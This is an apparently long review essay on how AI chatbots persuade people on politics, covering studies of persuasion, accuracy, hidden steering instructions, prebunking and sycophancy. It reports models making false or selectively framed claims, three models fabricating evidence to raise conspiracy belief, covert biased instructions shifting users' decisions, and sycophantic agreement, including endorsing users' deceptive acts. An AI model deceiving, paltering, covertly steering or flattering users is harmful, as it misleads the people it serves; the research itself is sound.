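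Evidence from Britain is stronger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. By contrast, most of the warmth partisans gained from talking to out-party chatbots disappeared within a week. If this difference is real, chatbots may be better at changing people's policy opinions than at making them like their opponents.

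The chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-wing ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in their commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that this was true across countries and models, even though the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's first message scored about 35 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris chatbot's, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the fourth message, the gap was under 10 points.

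Another AI model assigned these scores, and the published examples suggest that it penalized one-sidedness as well as error. It gave a 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and labeled it "subjective and heavily biased". Persuasive messages are one-sided by design, so the scores probably understate both chatbots' accuracy. That alone wouldn't explain why one scored so much lower than the other.

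### Why more persuasive chatbots tend to be less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive, which *Science* later published. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and varied the models' size, training and instructions. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values worked less well than the instruction simply to be persuasive, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

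Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, with each additional claim corresponding to about 0.3 more points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) supports the idea that quantity matters. In its experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions on British policy by 8.3 points, and AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models normally wrote almost 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write replies as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

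Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims made by the models. It rated 81% of them as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

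The evidence suggests that chatbots don't persuade by lying. Models that made more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information also didn't make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that has to produce many claims may make false ones because it runs out of accurate ones.

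If so, this is a problem for well-meaning developers too. A chatbot trained to reduce people's exaggerated beliefs about the other party as much as possible might learn to make more and more reassuring claims, some of them false.

Making a persuasive chatbot also takes few resources. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size can run on a laptop, so safeguards in commercial products would not stop a determined campaign.

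### Opinions and actions

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. After talking with a chatbot, people could go to a separate website and sign by entering their name and email address. Compared with people whose chatbot had discussed something neutral, those whose chatbot had encouraged them to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

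The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others produced the largest increase, 23.7 points.

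The experiments compared so few versions that they could have missed a moderate correlation. A more informative result is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, whereas the increase in signatures came mostly from people who had. The chatbots seem to have got people to act on opinions they already held.

Applied to partisan hostility, this suggests that a chatbot could lead partisans to act on their hostility without first changing their beliefs about the other side. It also suggests that correcting someone's beliefs might do little to change her behavior. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid for their time, so the results may not apply to more demanding actions.

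### When people don't know the chatbot is biased

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so their experience was closer to watching a campaign ad than to being steered.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing steering in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 hidden instructions that made it liberal or conservative, and compared these versions with a neutral one. The 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, knew only that they would be using AI language models.

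In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and made a final decision. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those of participants who talked with the neutral chatbot.

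In the other task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a legal form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used it like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. In five of eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot, the biased chatbots moved opinions significantly toward their bias. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no extra effect, because the neutral chatbot had already moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. A chatbot without partisan instructions can therefore move opinions, at least on subjects people know little about.

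People who recognized the bias were no less influenced by it than people who did not, though those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias. The most biased conversations may have been both the easiest to recognize and the most persuasive, which could hide any protection that recognition gave. The result is still a reason to doubt that knowing which side a chatbot favors is enough to protect people, but it can't settle whether explicit warnings would help.

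A chatbot can also favor a side without saying anything false. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* by Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), 336 Americans discussed defense spending with one of three chatbots that gave the same accurate budget facts. One framed the facts around values that favor lower spending, another framed them around values that favor higher spending, and the third was neutral. The two value-framed chatbots moved people's preferences in the intended direction compared with the neutral one.

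Some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives who talked with the chatbot favoring cuts became more committed to their original position, as did more than half of liberals who talked with the one favoring increases. Such resistance would limit steering if it were common, but this small exploratory study covered only one issue and lost about a third of its recruits. In the much larger British study, the most persuasive configurations had even greater effects on people who initially disagreed with the position being argued.

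### What happens without instructions to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to take a side, so the results show what steering could do, not how often it happens. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss a policy issue with models, only some of which were instructed to argue for one side. With those instructions, the models moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points. Without them, the researchers found no persuasive effect, and they could rule out one as large as the minimum they had set in advance as meaningful.

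This is reassuring about accidental steering, although a model's slant may still influence people who use it for months. Deliberate steering is more of a concern, because a company, government or campaign could do it just by writing instructions for the model.

Steering beliefs this way would also require people willing to talk to the chatbot. Participants in the British study averaged seven exchanges, though they could have stopped after two and still been paid. But they had signed up for a paid survey, and few people debate policy with a stranger's chatbot in their free time. Vargiu and Nai add that voters encounter many competing messages and can ignore a source they dislike. If both sides used chatbots, their effects might partly cancel out.

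The chatbots that researchers have used to reduce polarization are harder to classify. Lira Luttges and colleagues' chatbots only spoke for a party's supporters, whereas Hruschka and Appel's argued against people's most polarized policy views. Someone who values moderation may welcome such arguments, but someone who agreed only to learn about her opponents could reasonably object.

Kim and colleagues' study of an out-party chatbot that agreed with people shows that a chatbot can change how people see the other party, regardless of accuracy. The chatbot did not reliably change people's own policy positions, so it wasn't steering them.

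### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

The critics' worry would be less serious if chatbots could move people toward accurate beliefs more easily than toward false ones. In the first two conspiracy experiments, arguing against a theory changed beliefs no more on average than arguing for it, but it was more likely to produce large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

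The truth also had an advantage in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When it promoted the theory, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe.

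In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as effective at reducing belief in the theory, which fell by 11.0 points, but when it promoted the theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. In the rest, its effect was still about a third smaller than without the instruction.

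In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told the models to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so developers can evidently build a capable model that is hard to use for this kind of deception, though the other three companies had not done so. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though the share of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. This again suggests that lies are not what makes a chatbot persuasive.

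Requiring accurate claims therefore helps, but it can't solve the whole problem. Conversations that promoted conspiracy theories still raised belief when nearly everything the chatbot said was true. Among the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The chatbot could select suggestive facts and leave out context, a practice called paltering.

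Beliefs about the other party may be especially easy to distort in this way. Most of the evidence about a false conspiracy theory counts against it, so it is hard to argue for one using only true statements. But each American party has tens of millions of supporters, and a chatbot could accurately describe real extremists among them while giving a false impression of how common they are. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot can make partisans think worse of their opponents, but it probably can, since Dias, Aarslew and colleagues found that people accepted false statistics that made the other party look bad.

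True statistics can mislead too. People who had memorized what share of high earners belong to a party overestimated how many of that party's supporters are high earners. A chatbot instructed to say only true things could still quote the same figures.

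## Whether the conversation adds anything to the facts

Optimists and critics both assume that a conversation with a chatbot can change beliefs in a way that a page of text can't. If a paragraph of survey results works just as well, a chatbot is a needlessly complicated way to present them. It is also riskier, because an editor can check a paragraph before anyone reads it. Several experiments have compared chatbots with text or with human persuaders, but most measured people's own opinions, not their beliefs about the other party, so they provide only indirect evidence.

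### A chatbot that argues for the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports two randomized trials of a chatbot designed to make people's opinions more moderate. In the first, in December 2024, 811 Americans placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from ending all support for Ukraine (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). The midpoint was keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who chose it. The others could talk for six minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the treatment group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade participants to choose the midpoint, using a list of fact-checked arguments for each side.

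These participants moved 0.39 points further toward the midpoint than the control group (d = 0.42). Walter calls this a reduction in polarization of about 20 percentage points. That figure seems to be a share of people's starting distance from the midpoint, since everyone started one to three points away and 0.39 is about 20% of 2, the middle of that range. Most people did not change their answer. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58.

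About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the same question in a survey that Walter had disguised as an unrelated study. The effect was still statistically significant. The disguise makes it unlikely that people were just trying to please the researcher.

The control group also talked with a chatbot about Ukraine. Walter calls this chatbot neutral in the December 2025 version of the paper, but it was instructed to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them. The September 2025 version described it more accurately as one that "confirms participants' existing views". Such a chatbot could make people more extreme, which would exaggerate the benefit of the chatbot it was compared with. It probably had little effect of this kind, because the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group stayed the same.

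### The same arguments as text

Conversation sometimes persuades people more than a written message does. In their large British study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of talking with it. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, or about three percentage points in each case. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and 200 words take about a minute to read, so the chatbots had time to present many more facts. In the same study, chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive, so the advantage may come from the amount of information rather than the dialogue.

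Walter's second trial separates the two better, because every group had access to the same arguments. In August 2025, 838 Americans said whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year. Some then talked with a chatbot that had a list of arguments for moving people toward the midpoint of the scale. Others talked with a person from the opposite side, who could use the same list and would earn $1 for changing their partner's opinion. The rest only read the list.

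According to Walter, all three methods moved people toward the midpoint by roughly 10 percentage points, with no statistically significant differences between them. The detailed results slightly favor text. The shift was largest among readers and smallest among those who talked with a person, for whom it was not significant (p = 0.143). After adjustment for starting positions and other characteristics, both kinds of conversation left people about 0.13 points further from the midpoint than reading did, a borderline significant difference. With about 280 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.24 or more, so it may have missed a small advantage for either format.

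It also lacked a group that received no arguments. People who choose an unusually extreme answer once tend to choose a milder one the next time, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so some movement toward it was likely even without arguments. The paid persuaders moved 0.12 points toward the midpoint, about two-thirds the size of a 10% reduction. Their partners' arguments may account for some of that, but part of the apparent effect in all three groups could come from answering the question twice.

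Participants enjoyed the chatbot more than either alternative and felt that it addressed their concerns better. Neither rating predicted how much they changed their minds once Walter accounted for what they had learned and how much they trusted the source. The chatbot conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in the human ones. But each additional argument in a chatbot conversation was associated with less movement toward the midpoint, the opposite of what we would expect from the British study. Walter suspects that the later arguments contained little that was new. The chatbot also probably argued longest with the people it was failing to persuade.

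*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on factual beliefs, with 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Prebunking means rebutting a false claim before people encounter it. Participants either read an article written by GPT-4o or talked with a chatbot that drew on the same article. The treatment versions rebutted rumors about noncitizens voting or about dead people on the voter rolls, and the placebo versions covered other election topics. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims.

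Across the article and chatbot formats combined, prebunking reduced agreement with the rumors by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the election, the reduction was still 0.20 points. The articles reduced belief in the rumors about as much as the chatbots did, but the chatbots had somewhat larger estimated effects on confidence in the election.

However, only 624 people were in the article condition, because the researchers assigned about 90% of participants to chatbots. Scaling the published standard error to the group sizes gives a margin of error of about a third of a point for the difference between the formats. That is as large as the whole effect, so the experiment could have missed a substantial advantage for either format.

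Research on other subjects hasn't found a clear advantage for conversation either. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a short message tailored to the reader's demographics made people more likely to say they would get screened. A chatbot modeled on a counseling technique also did, but its effect wasn't detectably larger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that how well models persuaded people, relative to human persuaders, did not differ significantly between single messages and conversations. But it included only eight cases of single messages and four of conversations, so it was unlikely to detect a difference.

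Dialogue without evidence seems weak. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes follow-up research in which the conspiracy chatbots lost their effect when researchers told them to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

Human persuaders, even elite debaters, have not shown an advantage over chatbots either. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the debaters were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and messages from friends or doctors can be unusually effective. A Democrat might learn more about Republicans from a Republican cousin than from a chatbot.

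### What the tone of a conversation changes

The best evidence that conversation can add something comes from research on feelings. In their two experiments, Hruschka and Appel had chatbots argue against the most extreme view each participant held on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation or energy policy. One version argued bluntly, while another hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and ended every message with a sign that it was listening, such as a question. A control group talked with a chatbot about firefighters. All participants knew they were talking with an AI.

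The blunt chatbot and the listening one moderated people's opinions equally well. When the researchers combined the two experiments, the effects relative to the firefighter conversation were d = 0.28 and 0.27. In the first experiment alone, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

Feelings depended much more on the chatbot's manner. People who had talked with the listening chatbot felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them on the issue than people who had discussed firefighters (d = 0.23) or talked with the blunt chatbot (d = 0.55). The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have left people colder toward their opponents than a nonpolitical conversation did, even though it moderated their own opinions. People who had talked with the listening chatbot were also more willing than those who had talked with the blunt one to talk in the future with a human who disagreed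 with them (d = 0.29).

In the first experiment, a chatbot that hedged and acknowledged the other side, but did not add the listening behaviors, made people no warmer than the firefighter conversation did. Participants wrote more receptively to a receptive chatbot, but not when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different subject.

Walter's trials offer weaker support for an effect on feelings. In the second trial, only the chatbot made participants agree more that people with very different opinions on immigration share their moral values, and the increase was 2.9 points out of 100. In the first, the chatbot that argued for the midpoint made people no warmer toward their opponents than the control chatbot did. The treatments did not significantly change what people did in either trial. For example, participants in the second trial gave someone with the opposite opinion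 between 20 and 25 cents out of a dollar, whichever treatment they received.

Conversation plausibly has an advantage here because a page of text can't listen. But Hruschka and Appel had no text condition, and a generously written article might also make readers feel warmer. They also took all their measurements in a single sitting, and the warmth produced by other chatbots has faded quickly. Their result does complicate the claim that synthetic contact works mainly through information, because they deliberately varied the chatbot's manner.

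### Making people do the arguing

A chatbot can also get people to come up with arguments themselves. In classroom debates, students who have to argue against their own view tend to become less polarized. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether this works with a chatbot. They assigned 469 Americans to argue for or against their own view on subjects such as voting by mail, with GPT-5.1 taking the other side. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone.

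Contrary to the researchers' prediction, defending one's own view worked better than playing devil's advocate. It immediately shifted people's opinions further toward the other side (d = 0.20) and did more to narrow the difference between how they rated people who agreed with them and people who didn't (d = 0.21). This is probably because the chatbot argued against participants who defended their own view, but gave those who played devil's advocate an articulate defense of what they already believed. The devil's advocates reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had written the same kind of essay alone (d = 0.53). A collaborative tone helped the devil's advocates but made no significant difference to people defending their own view.

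Among people defending their own view, those who argued with the chatbot changed their opinions more than those who wrote an essay (d = 0.43). This doesn't show that dialogue works better than text, because the essay writers read no opposing arguments. A fairer comparison would have given them the chatbot's arguments to read.

Participants could return for a second session two weeks later. By then, the gap between their ratings of people who agreed and disagreed with them had widened again, although the second session asked about a new issue. The devil's advocates now rated themselves slightly better at taking other people's perspectives (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people make themselves may take longer to affect them. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance and had only ten essay writers for comparison.

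A Socratic chatbot asks people to develop their reasoning instead of arguing with them. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In the first, the chatbot prompted people to argue for their own position on gun regulation related to mental health. Those with extreme positions became more moderate than similar people who wrote a reflective paragraph, used an AI that helped them regulate their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar. In the second, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views again became more moderate than those who received grammar help. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

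Because the chatbot's job was to ask for arguments, not supply them, the comparison with reflective writing suggests that the exchange itself can do something that thinking alone does not. Braley (2025) registered what appears to be the first experiment, under the title *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, as a test of ways to improve people's arguments. But in the transcripts, moderation was associated with considering other perspectives more, not with arguing better. The chatbot's questions may have introduced some of those perspectives. After a month, the effects had lasted in only some cases and had barely spread to issues that people had not discussed.

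Asking people to explain themselves can also backfire. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people who wrote down their reasons for believing a financial misconception became 8.8% more entrenched in it than people who did an unrelated task. Discussing the misconception with a chatbot didn't correct it unless the researchers had told the chatbot to change people's minds. Socratic questions may therefore be better suited to softening opinions than to correcting factual errors such as a perception gap.

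### A moderate opinion and an accurate belief

Suppose a Democrat puts herself at 7 on Walter's immigration scale, completely opposed to admitting fewer immigrants, and thinks the average Republican is at 1, when the true average is 2.5. If a chatbot persuades her to move to 6, she has become more moderate but is still wrong about Republicans by 1.5 points. If she instead learns the true average, her misperception is corrected, and her own opinion can stay at 7. Walter, Hruschka and Appel, and the Stanford experiments all measured the first kind of change, persuasion.

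Corrections can also be checked against surveys of what Republicans say they think, but moderation has no comparable standard because a survey can't establish how many immigrants the country should admit. Walter acknowledged this problem in the September version, which contrasts political opinions with conspiracy theories, where the evidence clearly favors one side. He defended the midpoint on Ukraine partly because people tend to prefer the status quo and partly because it was the most popular answer. These are sensible reasons for choosing a target in an experiment, but they don't make the target correct. "The current level of support" would also mean something different whenever the government changed its policy. Hruschka and Appel add that moderation is not a worthy goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise at odds with a democratic constitution.

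Some of the other outcomes are less relevant to correction than they appear. In Walter's first trial, the chatbot that argued for the midpoint increased people's ratings of how well they could understand someone with an entirely different opinion. But the trial did not test whether they could describe that person's views accurately, and people can feel they understand their opponents while being wrong about them. Linegar and colleagues measured whether people believed false claims, but the claims were about how elections are run, not what the other party's voters think.

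The studies that measured beliefs about the out-party don't show whether the conversation adds anything to the facts. In the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, guesses became more accurate, but nobody was given the same information to read without a conversation. Kim and colleagues changed perceptions of the parties without changing people's own opinions, but they couldn't tell whether the new perceptions were accurate. The megastudy's policy chatbot was a simple quiz.

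### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to give some people survey facts as text, give others the same facts in a conversation, and compare their perception gaps afterward. No published study appears to have done this.

Researchers have already developed most of what they would need to compare a conversation with a text that gives the same facts. They could adapt the text from *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information*, a study of the 2022 Brazilian elections. Participants guessed how many out of ten supporters of Lula and of Bolsonaro, the two main candidates, backed a policy, and then saw the real figures from an earlier wave of the same survey. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) similarly showed people the gap between their guesses and the other party's actual views. It also notes that some corrections begin by saying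 that people are often wrong about the other party. Researchers would have to include such a statement in both the conversation and the text, or in neither.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) offers a way to keep the content of the conversation the same. Its chatbot worked from a fixed list of facts, and its instructions were updated to show the facts it had not yet mentioned. Participants could end the conversation once it had covered them all. The researchers would still need to check the transcripts, because a model may add claims of its own, including caricatures of the party. A third group, with neither the figures nor a political conversation, would show how much guesses improve when people just answer again. A fourth could talk with a chatbot that plays a typical out-partisan without any survey figures, as in synthetic contact.

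Testing people immediately would reveal little, because anyone who has just read that the average Republican is at 2.5 can repeat the number, so both formats would probably look very effective. Testing them again a month later, with some questions that neither format had covered, would be more informative. Someone who learns that she was wrong about Republicans and the environment might become less sure of what they think about immigration, or she might treat the environment as an exception. A chatbot could ask her what she makes of the figure and explain why some Republicans hold that view, so conversation would have its best chance of beating text on the questions neither had covered.

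To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between the two formats, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each. That is more than five times as many as in Walter's second trial, but a small fraction of the number who took part in the British persuasion study. It would also help to look separately at people whose first guesses were furthest off, since *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* cites earlier research in which corrections affected only those who had made larger errors.

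Even if people learned the facts equally accurately from text and conversation, they might not be equally willing to use both. Walter's participants enjoyed the chatbot more than the text, but this made no difference to their opinions because he paid them to finish either one. Outside an experiment, people can stop reading at any time, so a chatbot that holds their attention longer might correct more beliefs by presenting more of the facts.

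## What everyday assistants do to political views

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use an ordinary assistant that nobody has told to correct or persuade them. Some fear that these assistants tell each side what it wants to hear, or that they draw everyone toward the same opinions. Assistants show signs of both tendencies, but studies testing ordinary models on people have found modest effects or none. None of these studies measured the perception gap, so they provide only indirect evidence about what partisans believe about each other.

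Survey estimates of how common political use is vary widely. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used AI for election information and another survey in which 40% had. Question wording probably explains much of the difference. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them, or roughly a fifth of all adults. In addition, 65% of Americans at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results, which they can read without opening a chatbot.

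### Why agreement could mislead

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with their views. It comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out that a chatbot will probably agree with you whether you suggest that movies are getting longer or shorter.

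Sycophancy is common in personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers think this happened because sycophantic answers rarely mention the other person's perspective. In a political conversation, the missing perspective would be that of the other party's supporters.

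Agreeable answers can also make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose a Democrat wonders whether 10% or 50% of Republicans would reject an election they lost, and thinks the two figures equally likely. If she met three Republicans at random and all three would reject it, she should become 99% sure of the higher figure, because that outcome is 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) as likely if the figure is 50% as if it is 10%. But an assistant that looks for examples to fit her suspicion could find three such Republicans in either case, so its examples should not change her mind. If she treats them as a random sample, she will wrongly become 99% sure.

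### A sycophantic assistant that brought people closer

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether an ordinary chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much money to share with a stranger, or how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions, they then chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Before others, they either chatted with a version instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning or didn't use a chatbot.

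The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and the chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people apart in these tasks. The gap shrank by 0.13 standard deviations even when Conlon and Schwardmann measured the outcome exactly as they had described it to the experts.

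Their explanation is that the chatbot's information had more effect than its flattery. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons to lean the other way. If a chatbot gives her three points for her view and two against it, the two against may be the only ones she hadn't thought of. In tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors also fell by 0.12 standard deviations, as we would expect if they were learning something.

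Sycophancy weakened the effect. The more sycophantic chatbot supported the participant's leaning with 77% of its considerations, and people who talked to it ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat. Based on a straight line through the two chatbots' results, a conversation would start to drive people apart when about 80% of the considerations supported the user, a rough figure that applies only to these tasks. But Conlon and Schwardmann tested the opening replies of 54 other models, and all were less sycophantic than the chatbot with the added instruction.

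Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that these results may not extend to partisan politics. A few tasks involved policy or fairness, but none mentioned a party, and few people tie their political identity to how much they save. The researchers also wrote a default opening message for every conversation, which participants edited only 14% of the time. A real user might ask a more loaded question and get a more one-sided answer.

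### Familiar political issues

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their beliefs did the opposite. But these chatbots were instructed to agree or disagree. Standard models without such instructions had no effect on attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann note. Aldahoul and colleagues also found no persuasive effect when models weren't instructed to take a side.

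So an ordinary assistant narrowed differences over economic decisions but did not change political attitudes. This may be because people have already heard most of the arguments about familiar political controversies, whereas few have thought carefully about how to divide a contest prize when luck may have decided the winner. That explanation would fit the study by Fisher and colleagues, in which even a neutral chatbot changed opinions on obscure political topics.

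Both studies suggest that sycophantic chatbots influence users more through one-sided information than through flattery. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts, and say that validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect better than its flattery did. An assistant that praises the user but presents both sides is therefore probably less of a problem than one that has a neutral tone but selects facts to suit her.

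Users may have trouble noticing that kind of selection. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic ones, which could give companies a reason to make assistants more agreeable. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer being agreed with to being challenged but have little desire for more agreement than assistants already offer.

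### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

An assistant can also adapt to a user by remembering earlier conversations. OpenAI withdrew an overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025. In a statement at the time, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

CITP tested how ChatGPT's memory affects its answers in real accounts during the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and had them install a browser extension that asked political questions through their accounts, each twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges scored the slant of each answer on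 a seven-point scale from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican). The judges were not told which answers ChatGPT had written with memory on.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's side. Based on CITP's figures, this works out to a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so memory would separate the answers that Democrats and Republicans receive by less than 0.2 points. The difference came from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for made an outright recommendation.

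The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change as they refine the analysis. The shift is small, so a single answer probably wouldn't affect anyone much. But it consists of selective emphasis, which seems to be the part of sycophancy that changes minds, and a regular user would receive many such answers. The audit recorded only what ChatGPT wrote and didn't measure whether the answers influenced readers.

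### Users who announce their politics

Assistants adapt much more when the user has just told them what she thinks. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most, the user revealed a view on a topic over several messages, then asked for the system's own position and pressed twice for a direct answer.

The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted an answer as taking no position if the system gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides. The last column gives the lowest and highest average positions among the user groups, excluding answers that took no position.

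| System | Answers taking no position | Average position, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate throughout |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

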